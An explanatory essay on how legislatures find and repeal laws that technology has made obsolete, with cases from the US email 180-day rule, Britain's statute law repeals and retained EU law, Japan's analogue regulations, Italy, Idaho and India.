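# How legislatures find and repeal laws that technology has made obsolete

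## How technology makes a law obsolete, and why the law stays in force

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. A regulation is a binding rule that a government agency makes under power given by a statute. Legislatures pass statutes one at a time, often over centuries, so many countries also codify them, arranging them by subject into a single code. The United States Code, for example, collects the permanent federal statutes under numbered titles, and most federal crimes are in title 18. In most legal systems a statute stays in force, however old or disused, until the legislature repeals it by passing another statute. *Background Notes on Statute Law Repeals (SLR)*, from the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of Quia Emptores, a statute of 1290 that English land law still relies on.

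A law usually stays in force as circumstances change, because most statutes have no expiry date and most courts do not apply desuetude, the doctrine that a law long ignored and unenforced loses its force without repeal. However, a few courts do recognise desuetude, and a legislature can attach a sunset clause, under which a law expires on a set date unless renewed. A provision is obsolete when it is still in force but its purpose has gone, other means now serve that purpose, or it no longer fits the technology it governs.

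### How a law falls out of date

Sometimes the practice a rule governs more or less disappears. The "mailbox rule" in contract law, for example, settles when an acceptance sent by post takes effect. Bennett Moses (2007) points out in *Recurring Dilemmas* that nobody needs it where people normally write to each other instantly. Judges made that rule, but a statute about a vanished practice is unnecessary for the same reason.

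In other cases, people start doing the same thing with a new technology that the law's wording doesn't cover. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which at the time meant copying to digital tape. Copying then moved to the internet. The Act covers only tape and closely related technologies, so it has produced no compensation for the far larger volume of copying online.

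A law can also become obsolete because its procedures assume paper or physical presence. American courts used to admit a business record without its author's testimony only if, among other conditions, the entry was the original or the first permanent copy. Computer systems constantly update their records and discard the earlier versions, so there is no original to produce, and the printout brought to court is usually made just before the trial. Many courts changed the rule to admit printouts.

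Finally, a fixed number or time limit can stop marking what legislators intended. The best-known American example is the 180-day limit for stored email, and the computing thresholds in recent AI statutes are the same kind of fixed number.

Bennett Moses instead divides the legal problems that follow technological change into four kinds: a need for new law, uncertainty about how old rules apply, old rules that cover too much or too little, and obsolescence. She would put the trouble with business records under rules that cover too little. She reserves obsolescence for rules whose target has gone, rules whose factual justification has gone, and rules that technology has made too expensive to enforce. Critics have called copyright unenforceable on the internet, and doping bans unenforceable once athletes have undetectable drugs, though the wording of both rules still fits and their purpose still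 stands.

A change in the facts can also make a statute work against its purpose. To protect cattle drovers, some American states passed statutes that let farmers recover for damage by cattle only if they had put up a lawful fence. Then barbed wire made it cheap to fence large tracts of land. Farmers put up fences, and the statutes, which legislators had meant to keep the range open, no longer did so.

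Bennett Moses argues that drafting alone cannot keep laws from becoming obsolete, even with the "technology-neutral" wording that lawyers often recommend. She uses car brakes as an example. A rule that every car must have anti-lock brakes favours one device. A rule that every car must stop within a certain distance treats all existing brakes alike, but it would be unfair to a future car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. A rule that states the real goal, that everyone must act so as to preserve human life, would be perfectly neutral, but no manufacturer could use it. She concludes that agencies, courts and law reform bodies have to keep adjusting rules after they are written.

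### The pacing problem

Writers on technology policy call the general complaint the pacing problem. The legal scholar Gary Marchant did much to establish the term, partly as co-editor of a 2011 book on the gap between new technologies and their legal oversight. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, describes it in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) as the notion that innovation increasingly outpaces laws and regulations. He thinks it forces governments to rethink how they regulate many sectors. In a companion essay for the Technology Liberation Front (2018), Thierer quotes the bioethicist Wendell Wallach, who says "There has always been a pacing problem" but worries about the acceleration.

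Most of the literature on law lagging behind technology is about new devices or businesses that no rule covers. Obsolete law involves the same delay, but here a rule exists and should be repealed or amended. Bennett Moses is wary of describing law and technology as being in a race, because this treats them as two objects whose positions could be measured, when the actual complaints are of several different kinds.

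Some scholars reject this pessimism. In *Runaway Technology*, Fairfield writes that "law can keep up" and regards law as a social technology for governing behaviour as tools change. Dickinson (2026) argues that the danger lies in how legislatures respond. On this account, a breakthrough provokes wonder, then fear, then a special statute that protects incumbents and proves brittle, whereas the general principles of the common law (the law that judges build up case by case) would have coped. The email rule gives some support to the point about brittleness, but it fits less easily with the claim that general principles are enough.

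### The 180-day rule for stored email

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 as part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. Its section *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* governs how the government can make an email company hand over the contents of a customer's messages. For a message in electronic storage for 180 days or less, the government needs a search warrant, so it must first persuade a judge that there is probable cause. After 180 days, the government has two easier options. It can use a subpoena, which an agency or a grand jury can issue without a judge's prior approval, or it can get a court order by offering "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable grounds to believe the messages are relevant and material to a criminal investigation. Both options require notice to the customer, but the government may be able to delay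 it.

The 180-day limit made sense in 1986. Calabrese (2015) told the House Judiciary Committee that disk space was then so expensive that nobody contemplated long-term storage. Legislators assumed that a user who left a message on a server for 180 days had abandoned it, and that abandoned messages deserved less privacy. Storage then became cheap, and people began to keep everything on the server, sometimes for decades. The rule can still be applied exactly as written, but a message's age no longer indicates that the user has abandoned it. A search for old-fashioned vocabulary would not find that kind of failure.

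Even the government's lawyers stopped defending the distinction. Tyrangiel (2013) testified for the Justice Department before a House subcommittee in *Electronic Communications Privacy Act*. Salgado (2015), Google's director of law enforcement and information security, reminded Congress in *Written Testimony of Richard Salgado* that the department had conceded there was "no principled basis" for treating email differently on either side of the line.

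By then, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers four states, had ruled in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in email, however long a company has stored it. The court held that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, therefore requires the government to get a warrant. According to the law firm ZwillGen, email companies across the country now commonly cite *Warshak* and insist on a warrant.

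Congress has still not changed the statute. Counsel Stack's online copy of the section, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, still had the 180-day wording in mid-2026. The latest attempt to remove it, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Email Privacy Act* (2026), went to the Judiciary Committee on May 22, 2026, and PolicySoup's bill tracker page, *Email Privacy Act*, showed it still in committee in late August. One of its Senate sponsors, Ron Wyden, complained in a statement from the Office of Rep. Warren Davidson's *Davidson Introduces Bill to Require Warrants to Access Americans' Emails* (2026) that only a single appeals court decision keeps the government from accessing old email without a warrant. This complicates Dickinson's thesis, because a general principle did repair the rule in practice, but the repair depends on one regional court's decision and on the companies'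 willingness to rely on it.

### Why nobody removes it

The 180-day rule has survived despite broad support for replacing it and several bills to reform the law. In April 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to replace the rule with a warrant requirement for all stored email, according to a Reuters report in Fortune (2016). The bill had 315 sponsors among the 435 members, and more than a quarter of senators had endorsed a similar measure. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* lists three major reform bills before that Congress.

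The bill then went to the Senate, where a committee chairman can decline to take a bill up. It was an election year, and Fortune reported doubt that the Judiciary Committee's chairman, Charles Grassley, meant to move it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the financial markets, also opposed the bill. Its head of enforcement warned of "a dangerous digital shelter for fraudsters". Techdirt's *SEC And Chuck Grassley Still Trying To Stop Email Privacy Act* (2016) quoted the warning with scorn, which is a little unfair. The SEC brings civil cases and cannot apply for a search warrant, so a warrant rule without exceptions would remove a way of obtaining emails that it had under the old law. According to The Century Foundation, Senator Dianne Feinstein sought an exemption for civil agencies at the SEC's request.

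An amendment stopped the bill in June. Senator John Cornyn, who had endorsed similar reform, proposed widening the FBI's warrantless access to people's browsing history, and the sponsors withdrew the bill from the committee's agenda, as The Washington Times (2016) reported. The bill never left committee. The House passed the reform again in 2017, but the Senate again did not. Hardly anyone involved defended the 180-day line itself. But a popular bill gives legislators a good chance to pass other proposals by attaching them to it, and the sponsors had to choose between accepting a worse bill and dropping it.

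The case shows several causes of legislative inertia. An American bill normally has to get through a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, then past the president. A refusal at any stage leaves the old rule in force, and no one has to vote to keep it. Committees also have limited time, and time spent on a 1986 email provision is taken from the budget or whatever is in the news.

A law can also stay in force because those who gain from it have more reason to act than those who lose. In *Sunrises without Sunsets*, a 1995 article in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, McKinley argues, without measuring the effect, that a statute usually creates a small group that benefits from it, works for the agency or enjoys favourable treatment, and that this group defends it energetically. Everyone else bears a small share of the cost and has no reason to study the matter. The SEC's position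 fits this pattern well, but the email case as a whole fits only in part, since large technology companies lobbied hard for the change and still lost. *Warshak* has probably weakened the pressure to change the statute further, because a user whose provider already demands a warrant feels no harm from it.

An obsolete law can also stay in force because no one may have the job of finding it, or a particular reason to look. In Britain, a 1965 statute requires the Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart to keep all of the law under review, including the repeal of obsolete enactments. In the United States, an office in the House of Representatives compiles the federal code and can recommend the repeal of defunct provisions, but authority over the content of those still in operation is divided among committees and agencies by subject. The Law Commission observes that statutes tend to become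 obsolete gradually, usually without a single event that makes them so. There is therefore usually no particular day on which anyone has a reason to check. In California, an 1872 provision conclusively presumed that a husband living with his wife was the father of her child unless he was impotent. Lawyers were using blood tests as evidence in paternity suits from the 1930s, but the state did not change the rule to allow for them until 1980.

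### Dead text and live rules

Some obsolete law has no effect. A spent provision has already done its only job, such as requiring a single report, and most of what the British commissions propose for repeal is of this kind or close to it. Such provisions do modest harm, because lawyers waste time on them and the public may be misled by laws that "masquerade as live law", in the Commission's phrase. The remedy is to delete them, with a savings provision to protect rights, duties and proceedings that arose under the law before its repeal. Britain has a general savings provision in its Interpretation Act of 1978. The main risk is repealing text that still has effect, since parts of a single statute can expire at different times. A clause that confers pension rights can matter for generations after the committee set up by the same statute has stopped meeting.

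Other obsolete law still binds people, and deleting it may do no good or may do damage. Bennett Moses sees no real reason to repeal the Audio Home Recording Act, since anyone who still wants to achieve its original goal needs a new statute on a different kind of copying. The email rule is harder, because the section that contains the 180-day limit also contains the warrant requirement for newer messages. Repealing the whole section would remove that protection, and deleting only the limit would leave open what the SEC should do instead. In *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, Pell and Salgado (2026) propose a single warrant rule for all content. To make it work, they also rewrite the definition of the services covered, add notice to users, let courts exclude evidence the government obtained unlawfully, and deal with criminal defendants who need messages that might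 clear them. Legislators could disagree on each of these policy choices.

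## Finding obsolete laws by hand

Britain's two Law Commissions jointly search the statute book for obsolete laws, and they mostly keep to laws that nobody would defend. This avoids the kind of policy dispute that has stalled reform of the email rule in the United States, but it also means they mostly leave rules like that one alone.

### The British method

A law becomes a candidate for repeal when it is "no longer of practical utility", in the Law Commission's phrase. This covers spent provisions and some laws that still have effect on paper.

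The Commission lists nine kinds of provision that its repeal bills commonly remove. Five of them are debris from the making of statutes:

- references to provisions that Parliament has already repealed
- repealing clauses themselves, such as "Section 33 is repealed"
- commencement clauses, which set the date a law takes effect, once the whole Act is in force
- transitional rules and savings provisions that are spent
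- one-off duties that somebody has performed

The other four are references to bodies that have closed or lost their purpose, references to matters that social or economic change has made irrelevant (the Commission mentions tithes and tin mines), references to Acts that newer legislation or a treaty has replaced, and powers that nobody has used for many years. A careful reader can spot much of this obsolete law from the text alone, but finding the rest depends on facts outside the statute book.

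The next step is research. When the Statute Law (Repeals) Act 2013 became law, the Commission's chairman, Sir David Lloyd Jones, said the work "often requires painstaking legal and historical research" (WiredGov, *Repealing old law*, 2013). The Act repealed 295 railway Acts, and many of the projects behind them had collapsed in the banking crisis of 1866. Somebody has to look up whether a railway company failed before it laid any track, because the wording of its Act doesn't show this.

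The researcher also has to know what the modern law says on the subject. An Act of 1554 declared that a queen has the same royal power as a king. Parliament could safely repeal it because the Interpretation Act 1978 already provides that references to the sovereign normally mean whoever is on the throne. Similarly, repealing an old ban often does not make the activity legal, because a newer Act already bans it, as the Law Commission explains in a review of its repeals from 1965 to 2010.

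The Commissions then write notes on each proposed repeal and consult anyone it might affect. One proposal can go to the responsible department in London, the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish governments, and the UK government's separate offices for those three nations. It may also go to local councils, trade bodies and individuals. The Commissions also use the notes to ask for information they can't find in a library. For example, an Act may preserve an old arrangement until a particular official leaves office or somebody repays a loan, and often only the department or organisation concerned knows whether that has happened.

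After consultation, the Commissions send the government a report with a draft Statute Law (Repeals) Bill. The bill can repeal any obsolete Act of the Westminster Parliament throughout the United Kingdom, and sometimes in the Isle of Man. The Commission argues that Parliament can rely on these bills because independent lawyers do the research and political considerations do not influence their contents.

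Drafters don't have to write a separate savings provision for every Act, because the general one, section 16 of the Interpretation Act 1978, applies unless the repealing Act shows a contrary intention. Under section 16, a repeal does not revive anything that was no longer in force, so deleting the words "Section 33 is repealed" does not bring section 33 back. Section 16 also preserves existing rights, duties and proceedings, as well as the penalties for offences committed under the old law.

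Section 16 preserves rights that people already have, but it does nothing for people who will need the old rule later. This makes it risky to repeal a statute like Quia Emptores, passed in 1290. Under that statute, someone who buys freehold land takes the seller's place instead of becoming the seller's feudal tenant, and freehold sales still depend on this rule. The Commission describes some provisions of this sort as virtually unrepealable, and it warns against treating age as a sign of obsolescence.

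### The record since 1856

As attorney general in 1616, Sir Francis Bacon urged the repeal of statutes that were "sleeping and not of use but yet snaring and in force". Parliament passed its first general act repealing such statutes in 1856. It had passed 34 by 1908, mostly on the advice of a committee of lawyers, but passed only three between 1909 and 1952. Parliamentary Counsel, who draft the government's bills, took over the work in 1953 and produced nine acts by 1966. Since 1965 the Law Commissions have produced 19 repeal bills, all of which Parliament enacted, removing more than 3,000 whole Acts and parts of thousands of others.

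The Law Commission attributes this to having a permanent team with no other duties, which could look across every department's laws and pass its experience from one project to the next. It says no other law reform agency in the world has set aside staff in this way. The number of acts does not prove that the arrangement is better, since Parliamentary Counsel's bills passed at a faster rate, but the bills vary greatly in size. The 2013 Act alone repealed 817 whole Acts, roughly a quarter of the total since 1965, and parts of 50 others.

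More than half of those 817 Acts fell into five groups. Besides the 295 railway Acts, there were 57 that raised money for the parish poor, 40 about the city of Dublin, 38 about railway companies in British India and the East Indies, and 16 that taxed beer in parts of Scotland. Working by subject probably saves research time, because a lawyer who has learned the history of failed railways can apply it to hundreds of Acts. It also means that the large totals come from old local ventures that can only have troubled a few people. Lloyd Jones expected the colourful examples to attract attention, and pointed out that many of the repealed provisions were fairly recent.

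### Why the repeals stopped

Parliament has passed no Statute Law (Repeals) Act since 2013. In June 2015 the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission submitted their twentieth repeals report, *Statute Law Repeals* (2015), with another draft bill. According to the Law Commission's *Statute Law Repeals 20th Report*, the bill would repeal more than 200 Acts, with targets ranging from part of the Statute of Marlborough of 1267 to legislation of 2007. The government did not introduce it, which Sir David Bean, by then the chairman, recorded "with regret" in the Law Commission's *Annual Report 2016-17* (2017). The Law Commission's *Repeals* page still gives a total of 19 bills and lists no report after 2015.

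Bean gave no reason for the delay, but in his annual report he expected even more pressure than usual on Parliament's time as Britain prepared to leave the European Union. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Commission bills can use a special procedure that needs very little time in the main chambers. A bill about unjustified threats to sue over patents and trade marks used this procedure and became law in April 2017.

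The Commission's budget had also fallen by 53% since 2010-11. Its chief executive, Phillip Golding, wrote that it now needed project-specific funding to balance its books. Repeal work is poorly suited to such funding because it covers every department's laws and is no department's priority. The repeal team was also less protected from other work than before, and the lawyer in charge of repeals, Julia Jarzabkowski, spent part of the year helping with the bill on patent threats.

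The unfinished bill is easy to overlook. The Law Commission's public table of what became of its reports omits the 2015 repeals report. It also omits the 2012 one, which Parliament enacted in full, so the omission is little evidence of the bill's fate. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations* (2026) records no decision in the past year to reject any Commission proposal, and it does not include the 2015 repeals report in its list of projects still awaiting a decision, with their status unchanged.

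### Japan's search for analogue rules

Japan's government asked its officials to find rules that require people to use paper, turn up in person or check something by eye, rather than to judge whether each law was still useful. Japanese officials call these rules analogue regulations. In June 2022 a government commission on digital reform adopted a plan to review seven common types, along with rules that require filings on floppy disks or other named recording media. The minister in charge of the Digital Agency, which ran the review, told the commission that it covered some 40,000 laws, notices and circulars, and that officials started with about 5,000 provisions in laws.

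National officials did this work by hand, according to the minutes in the Digital Agency's *The Digital System Reform Review committee (9th meeting)* (2025). The table gives their results as of the end of September 2025, from the agency's progress report, *アナログ規制見直しに関する取組の進捗状況等について* (2025).

| What the rule requires | Provisions found | No change needed | Change needed | Review completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
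| Visual inspection | 3,546 | 1,548 | 1,998 | 1,976 |
| On-site audit | 161 | 20 | 141 | 141 |
| Periodic inspection | 1,495 | 322 | 1,173 | 1,162 |
| A full-time or resident person | 1,371 | 351 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| Training in person | 627 | 30 | 597 | 585 |
| Notices posted on paper | 1,119 | 254 | 865 | 780 |
| A visit to read documents | 1,748 | 457 | 1,291 | 1,280 |
| Floppy disks and similar media | 2,095 | 1,061 | 1,034 | 1,034 |
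| Other requests from business | 43 | 0 | 43 | 39 |
| Total | 12,205 | 4,043 | 8,162 | 8,017 |

A third of the provisions identified by officials needed no change. Some had already been abolished, as the Digital Agency's *Data Definition* explains. Even among rules about floppy disks, which are among the easiest obsolete rules to recognise, half needed no change. Ministries had finished 7,835 reviews by September 2024, according to the Digital Agency's *アナログ規制見直しの取組状況* (2024), and completed only 182 more in the following year. Of the 145 reviews still outstanding, 85 concern rules on paper notices.

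The work went quickly largely because most of it did not require amending statutes. Ministers could revise most of the seven types themselves by changing cabinet orders and ministerial ordinances, according to Japanese Law Translation's *About the Act to Advance Reforms of Digital Regulations*. The Diet, Japan's parliament, dealt with most of what remained in a single act of June 2023. The act let people read online many notices that had previously been posted only on a board or an office wall, while keeping the physical notices. It also widened a general statute on online filing to cover procedures that had required a floppy disk.

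In other cases a ministry only issued a circular saying how to apply the old wording. One regulation requires late-night entertainment venues to take measures against nuisance by their customers. In March 2024 the police issued a circular allowing webcams alongside human patrols, according to the Digital Agency's *デジタル原則を踏まえたアナログ規制の見直しに係る工程表のフォローアップ* (2024). The agency's *デジタル原則を踏まえたアナログ規制の見直しに係る見直し方針のフォローアップ* (2024) reports that the official standard for laminated timber relied on grading by eye, and that the agriculture ministry amended the standard itself to allow digital methods. Issuing a circular is quicker than amending the rule, but someone who reads only the regulation will not learn that cameras are allowed. The Digital Agency has found that few ministries effectively informed the people affected, and local governments complained that news of the changes often did not reach their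 offices.

Ministries also resisted at first, saying they could not relax a rule without knowing whether any technology could replace the human inspector safely and effectively. The agency received about 4.5 billion yen for 32 trials. It published a map that matches rules with possible substitutes, and a catalogue of more than 200 products. The British Commissions rarely face this problem, because a spent provision needs no substitute.

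Since autumn 2022, Japan's Digital Agency has also examined every bill that ministries plan to submit to the Diet. In the ordinary session of 2025, 27 of the 59 bills contained 140 provisions that might require paper or physical presence. The agency confirmed that 136 of them would allow digital methods, in many cases because the ministry would issue a notice saying so when the law took effect. It accepted the other four unchanged because they concern inspections of people who might hide or destroy evidence. An official told the December meeting that no ministry would write floppy disks into new law any more and that the agency checked just in case, though seven of the 140 provisions did concern recording media.

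### Reports to Congress

The United States has repeatedly tried to repeal one kind of obsolete provision, the requirement that an agency send Congress a report. Congress passed acts ending batches of reports in 1928, 1980, 1982 and 1995. The first three named the reports to be dropped, while the 1995 act also set an end date for most periodic reports on a long list, a form of bulk repeal. Under the Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024, each federal agency must use its yearly budget documents to name the reports it considers out of date or repetitive (Ho, Karthik and colleagues, 2026, *The Abundance of Reports and Incapacity of States*). The people who write the reports do the searching, and they should know which ones are useless. But agencies must still produce a listed report until Congress repeals the requirement.

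Congress has had to keep returning to the problem, which suggests that it adds new duties faster than it removes old ones. The best measurement comes from the states. Ho and colleagues searched all fifty state codes with an AI tool and found that California's reporting requirements grew by roughly 400% between 2000 and 2025. About 30% of the state's recurring reports may never have been filed. They estimate that reporting could cost the federal government more than $1 billion a year. They also repeat Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch's example of a report on the Social Security Administration's printing operations that takes 95 employees four months.

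Legislators have little reason to hold back from requiring new reports. They often don't know what a report will cost, and they can defend each new requirement as a gain in transparency. Congress cannot just abolish all the reports, because some are worth the effort, such as the monthly federal jobs figures. Someone has to judge the old reports one at a time, while a single sentence in a bill can create a new one. Japan's screening of bills addresses that imbalance directly, but the American acts of 1928 to 1995 left it in place.

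### What limits the search

Searching by hand works well for checking facts that aren't in the text of a law. A lawyer can find out that a railway was never built, and a department can confirm that a loan has been repaid. Settling such questions before a bill reaches Parliament probably helps explain why all 19 British bills passed.

The British results depend on a very small staff, however. The more than 3,000 Acts repealed average only about 60 a year, and the work can slow when one experienced lawyer moves to another bill. There is also no count of what the searchers missed. The Commissions search the subjects they choose, so the number of Acts repealed does not show how much obsolete law remains in subjects they have not reached. Japan's figures have a similar gap, because they count only the provisions that officials found.

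Local governments in Japan still have much to do after they find provisions that may be obsolete. Each has several hundred to several thousand ordinances and rules, and searching them by keyword for analogue provisions, such as requirements for paper or physical presence, used to take weeks or months. In September 2025 the Digital Agency released a spreadsheet tool that lists these provisions in about a day. Staff must still decide whether each one really requires paper or presence, trace any national law behind it, and choose whether to amend it, issue a notice or leave it alone. In March 2025, before the tool came out, the agency surveyed 1,788 local governments and found that ten had finished the review and 1,040 had not decided whether to start.

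## Repealing laws in bulk, and repealing the wrong ones

The British repeal bills list the laws to remove and leave all others in force. Some governments have tried the reverse, setting a date on which every law of a certain class lapses unless somebody has put it on a list of laws to keep.

The choice between a repeal list and a keep list matters most for forgotten laws. If a repeal list omits an obsolete law, the law stays in force and continues to do whatever harm it was doing. If a keep list omits a useful law, the law is repealed, perhaps without anyone noticing until somebody needs it. A repeal list therefore requires accurate knowledge only of the laws on it and any provisions that depend on them, while a keep list requires a complete inventory and a decision on every law before the deadline. Keep lists are attractive because legislative inaction then removes laws instead of preserving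 them.

### Britain's retained EU law

When the United Kingdom left the European Union, it kept most EU rules as domestic law, known as retained EU law, so that businesses and courts would face no sudden gap. In September 2022 the government introduced the *Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Bill* to remove much of it. Clause 1 of the version that went to the House of Lords scheduled two classes of law for revocation at the end of 2023: regulations that ministers had made to carry out EU obligations, and EU legislation that had applied directly. Ministers and devolved governments could save a law by naming it in new regulations. Clause 2 let ministers postpone the deadline for particular laws, but not beyond 23 June 2026, the tenth anniversary of the Brexit vote.

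The government did not have a complete inventory. Its departments had listed 2,417 laws on a public dashboard in June 2022. That November, *Government finds 1,400 'forgotten' EU laws to ditch under Brexit bill* (Forrest, 2022) reported that officials had found many more at the National Archives, which maintains the official legislation database. The minister Nusrat Ghani wrote to the bill committee's chairs that the government had not verified the 1,400 figure (Ghani, 2022). The database also held EU laws that had never applied in Britain or had already been repealed, so departments had to check the search results. Some of the laws had no clear departmental owner.

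The count kept rising across successive versions of the UK government's *Retained EU law dashboard* (2023) and its successor, the *Retained EU law and assimilated law dashboard* (2026).

| Date of update | Laws on the dashboard |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | 2,417 |
| January 2023 | over 3,700 |
| May 2023 | over 4,800 |
| September 2023 | 4,994 |
| November 2023 | 5,020 |
| January 2024 | 6,757 |
| June 2024 | 6,735 |
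| January 2026 | 6,925 |
| July 2026 | 6,921 |

The last update to the public list before the planned deadline came in November 2023, and the next came three weeks after the deadline. The later update raised the total by 1,737 laws, about a quarter of the new figure. Departments had already repealed some of these laws and may have known about others before listing them. But under the original clause, any regulation among them that was still in force would have lapsed before it appeared on the list, unless a minister had saved it.

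Critics had warned of this. Lord Kerr, a former diplomat, read the bill as meaning that laws "not identified in time automatically vanish", according to Parallel Parliament's *Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Bill Debate* (2023). Another peer asked what a court should do if a citizen later relied on a law that nobody had discovered. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, Sir Jonathan Jones, a former head of the government's legal service, called the timetable "absurdly tight" and pointed out that the government had allowed itself longer just to make technical corrections to the same laws when Britain left the EU. The Public Law Project's *REUL Bill House of Lords Second Reading Briefing* (2023) called for the bill to be scrapped or, failing that, changed so that only laws on a published list would disappear at the deadline.

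In May 2023 the government switched to a repeal list. The *Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023* revoked the laws named in its first schedule at the end of that year and left the rest in force. It also gave ministers until 31 October to take a law off the list.

Ministers soon needed that power. The Department for Business and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023* (2023) reports that four of the 587 laws in the schedule were not obsolete. Two were EU decisions that the health and safety regulator needed to keep approving certain products containing copper. The third set out a common method for investigating accidents at sea and had to stay in force until its replacement was ready. The fourth gave officials the legal power to share the results of roadworthiness inspections with Northern Ireland and Gibraltar. Ministers also saved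 three laws on promoting farm products, but only for Northern Ireland, where repeal would have changed policy and there was no government to agree to it.

Four mistakes in 587 is an error rate below one percent. The regulations that saved these laws also revoked 93 others. Hansard's *Draft Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023* (2023) records that Justin Madders, speaking for the Labour opposition, applied the earlier error rate to those 93 and expected at least one mistake. His estimate works only if all seven rescued laws count as errors. If only the four do, the expected number is about 0.6. His other complaint, that 77 of the 93 laws had been missing from the dashboard a few weeks earlier, is harder to answer, because it means officials found them and judged them useless in a short time. Ministers made the regulations on 25 October, six days before they lost the power to rescue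 anything on the original list.

Some disagreements were about policy rather than fact. The Scottish Parliament's *Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Bill Schedule 1* (2023) mentions nine listed laws that the Scottish Government did not accept were obsolete. Scottish ministers asked the UK Government to keep two provisions behind a national programme for cutting air pollution, but it refused, according to SPICe Spotlight's *What retained EU law will be revoked by the end of 2023* (2023). Officials went on discussing a replacement for the programme, so it still served a purpose.

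The schedule removed 576 laws, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Retained EU Law Parliamentary Report* (2024). That is slightly fewer than remained on the list after some laws were rescued. Many were already defunct. For example, one of the later 93 extended the Sex Discrimination Act to the armed forces, but the Equality Act had replaced that act in 2010. The same report shows that departments intended to keep 3,012 of the 6,757 laws permanently. Under the original plan, ministers would have had to put each of these that fell within clause 1 on the keep list, or postpone its expiry, before the end of 2023.

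Progress slowed after the first wave. In early 2024 the government said it was on course to revoke or reform more than half of all retained EU law by June 2026. The UK government's *Assimilated Law Parliamentary Report* (2026) shows that it had dealt with 2,572 laws, or 37%, by December 2025. Most of the Act's special powers expired on 23 June 2026, and Solicitors Journal's *The quiet expiry of Brexit’s delegated powers* predicted that many later reforms would need a new Act of Parliament. The government has stopped tracking these laws and plans to take the dashboard offline in January 2027. The inventory never covered laws made by the devolved governments and legislatures.

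### Italy's law-cutting programme

Italy applied a keep list to a much larger body of law. Article 14 of Law 246 of 2005 provided for the repeal of all state legislative provisions published before 1 January 1970, with some exceptions, unless the government saved them. According to a paper from the Camera dei deputati, the lower house of parliament, Italians call the programme the *taglia-leggi*, or law-cutter, and the automatic repeal the guillotine.

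The government had to find out which laws still existed before it could decide which ones to keep, and this was again difficult. In an account hosted by Astrid, an Italian policy foundation, the speaker puts the number of legislative acts issued since 1861 at about 80,000, but warns against treating this as the number in force, since many acts were already repealed, disused or spent.

The Italian government sent parliament a draft list of laws to keep in September 2009 and issued it that December as legislative decree 179, known as the *salva-leggi*, or law-saver. A corrective decree followed. Parliament had meanwhile postponed the guillotine, the automatic repeal of older laws not on the list, until after the list was due. Astrid's *Relazione illustrativa dlgs salva leggi*, the explanatory report on the decree, describes the delay as a way to make the effect less traumatic.

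Even a good keep list raised technical questions. The Italian government can issue emergency decrees, which parliament must then convert into law by a separate statute. An expert told a committee of the Camera dei deputati that a keep list should preferably name both texts. The committee also asked what would happen to a surviving law that referred to a repealed one. Under the Italian constitution, parliament may delegate its lawmaking power to the government only for a defined purpose, and Zaccaria and Albanesi (2009) argued in *Parlamento e semplificazione normativa mediante abrogazione* that this delegation had an undefined object and vague criteria.

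The government also repealed laws by name, using emergency decrees in 2008 and another in 2012 that removed fifteen acts (Razza, 2016). In 2023 it proposed four bills, each covering a different period between 1861 and 1946, to repeal 22,588 royal decrees (Camera dei deputati, 2023). A fifth bill covered other kinds of act from before the republic. By the time the Senate approved the combined repeal in 2025, the list had grown to more than 30,000 acts (Cuneodice, *Addio, regio decreto. Approvata l’abrogazione di oltre 30mila norme prerepubblicane*).

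This is an odd result for a programme that was supposed to repeal every old law that was not listed. It may be partly because the 2005 law covered only provisions with the rank of legislation, which many royal decrees did not have. But the 2025 list also includes laws and decree-laws, which suggests that the guillotine left doubt about which old acts were still in force, and that parliament removed the doubt by naming the ones it was repealing.

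### Idaho's expiring code

All the regulations in Idaho's administrative code expire every year on 1 July unless the legislature extends them. Lawmakers normally do this in a single bill at the end of the session, called the "going-home" bill. In 2019 the bill failed because the House wanted to require both chambers to approve a rule, instead of just one, and the Senate disagreed (Davlin, 2019). The code contained 736 chapters, 8,278 pages and at least 72,000 restrictions, according to *Governor Little outlines process to keep administrative rules in effect* (Office of the Governor of Idaho, 2019).

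Rather than call lawmakers back, Governor Brad Little told agencies to reissue the rules they needed as "temporary and proposed" rules before the old ones expired. The Idaho Division of Financial Management (2019) sorted the chapters into those to keep in full, those to let expire, those to let expire in part, and those the state had rewritten and simplified. Agencies held more than 40 public meetings. Idaho Education News (2019) reported that officials planned the steps partly to avoid losing an important rule by accident.

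The governor's office dropped 139 chapters, cut sections from another 79, rewrote 31 and kept the rest unchanged, according to KOZE's *Majority of Idaho administrative rules slated to be kept published online* (2019). About a third of the chapters changed or disappeared. Idaho Education News' *Little republishes administrative rules* (2019) counted 595 chapters in the reissued set, covering 8,334 pages. That is more pages than the old code had, probably because each chapter came with a public notice, so page counts are a poor measure of what Idaho removed.

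Idaho avoided the British problem because its regulations were already in one published code, arranged by chapter and agency, so officials knew exactly what was about to expire. They still had only about ten weeks between the end of the session and the deadline, and most chapters survived unchanged.

The episode also shows that a keep list can shift power. The House had been trying to give the legislature more control over regulations, but when the bill failed, the governor got to decide which ones survived. *Idaho governor has unfettered chance to cut state rules* (Ridler, 2019) described this as sweeping authority over rules going back decades. If the rules had stayed in force by default, the quarrel between the chambers would have changed nothing. The reissued rules were temporary, and lawmakers were due to consider them in 2020.

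### India's repeal acts

India repeals laws by name. Its law minister told parliament in December 2025 that the government had dealt with 1,577 obsolete laws since May 2014, repealing 1,562 outright and re-enacting 15 (News On AIR, 2025). That is around 135 a year, more than twice the British Law Commissions' average.

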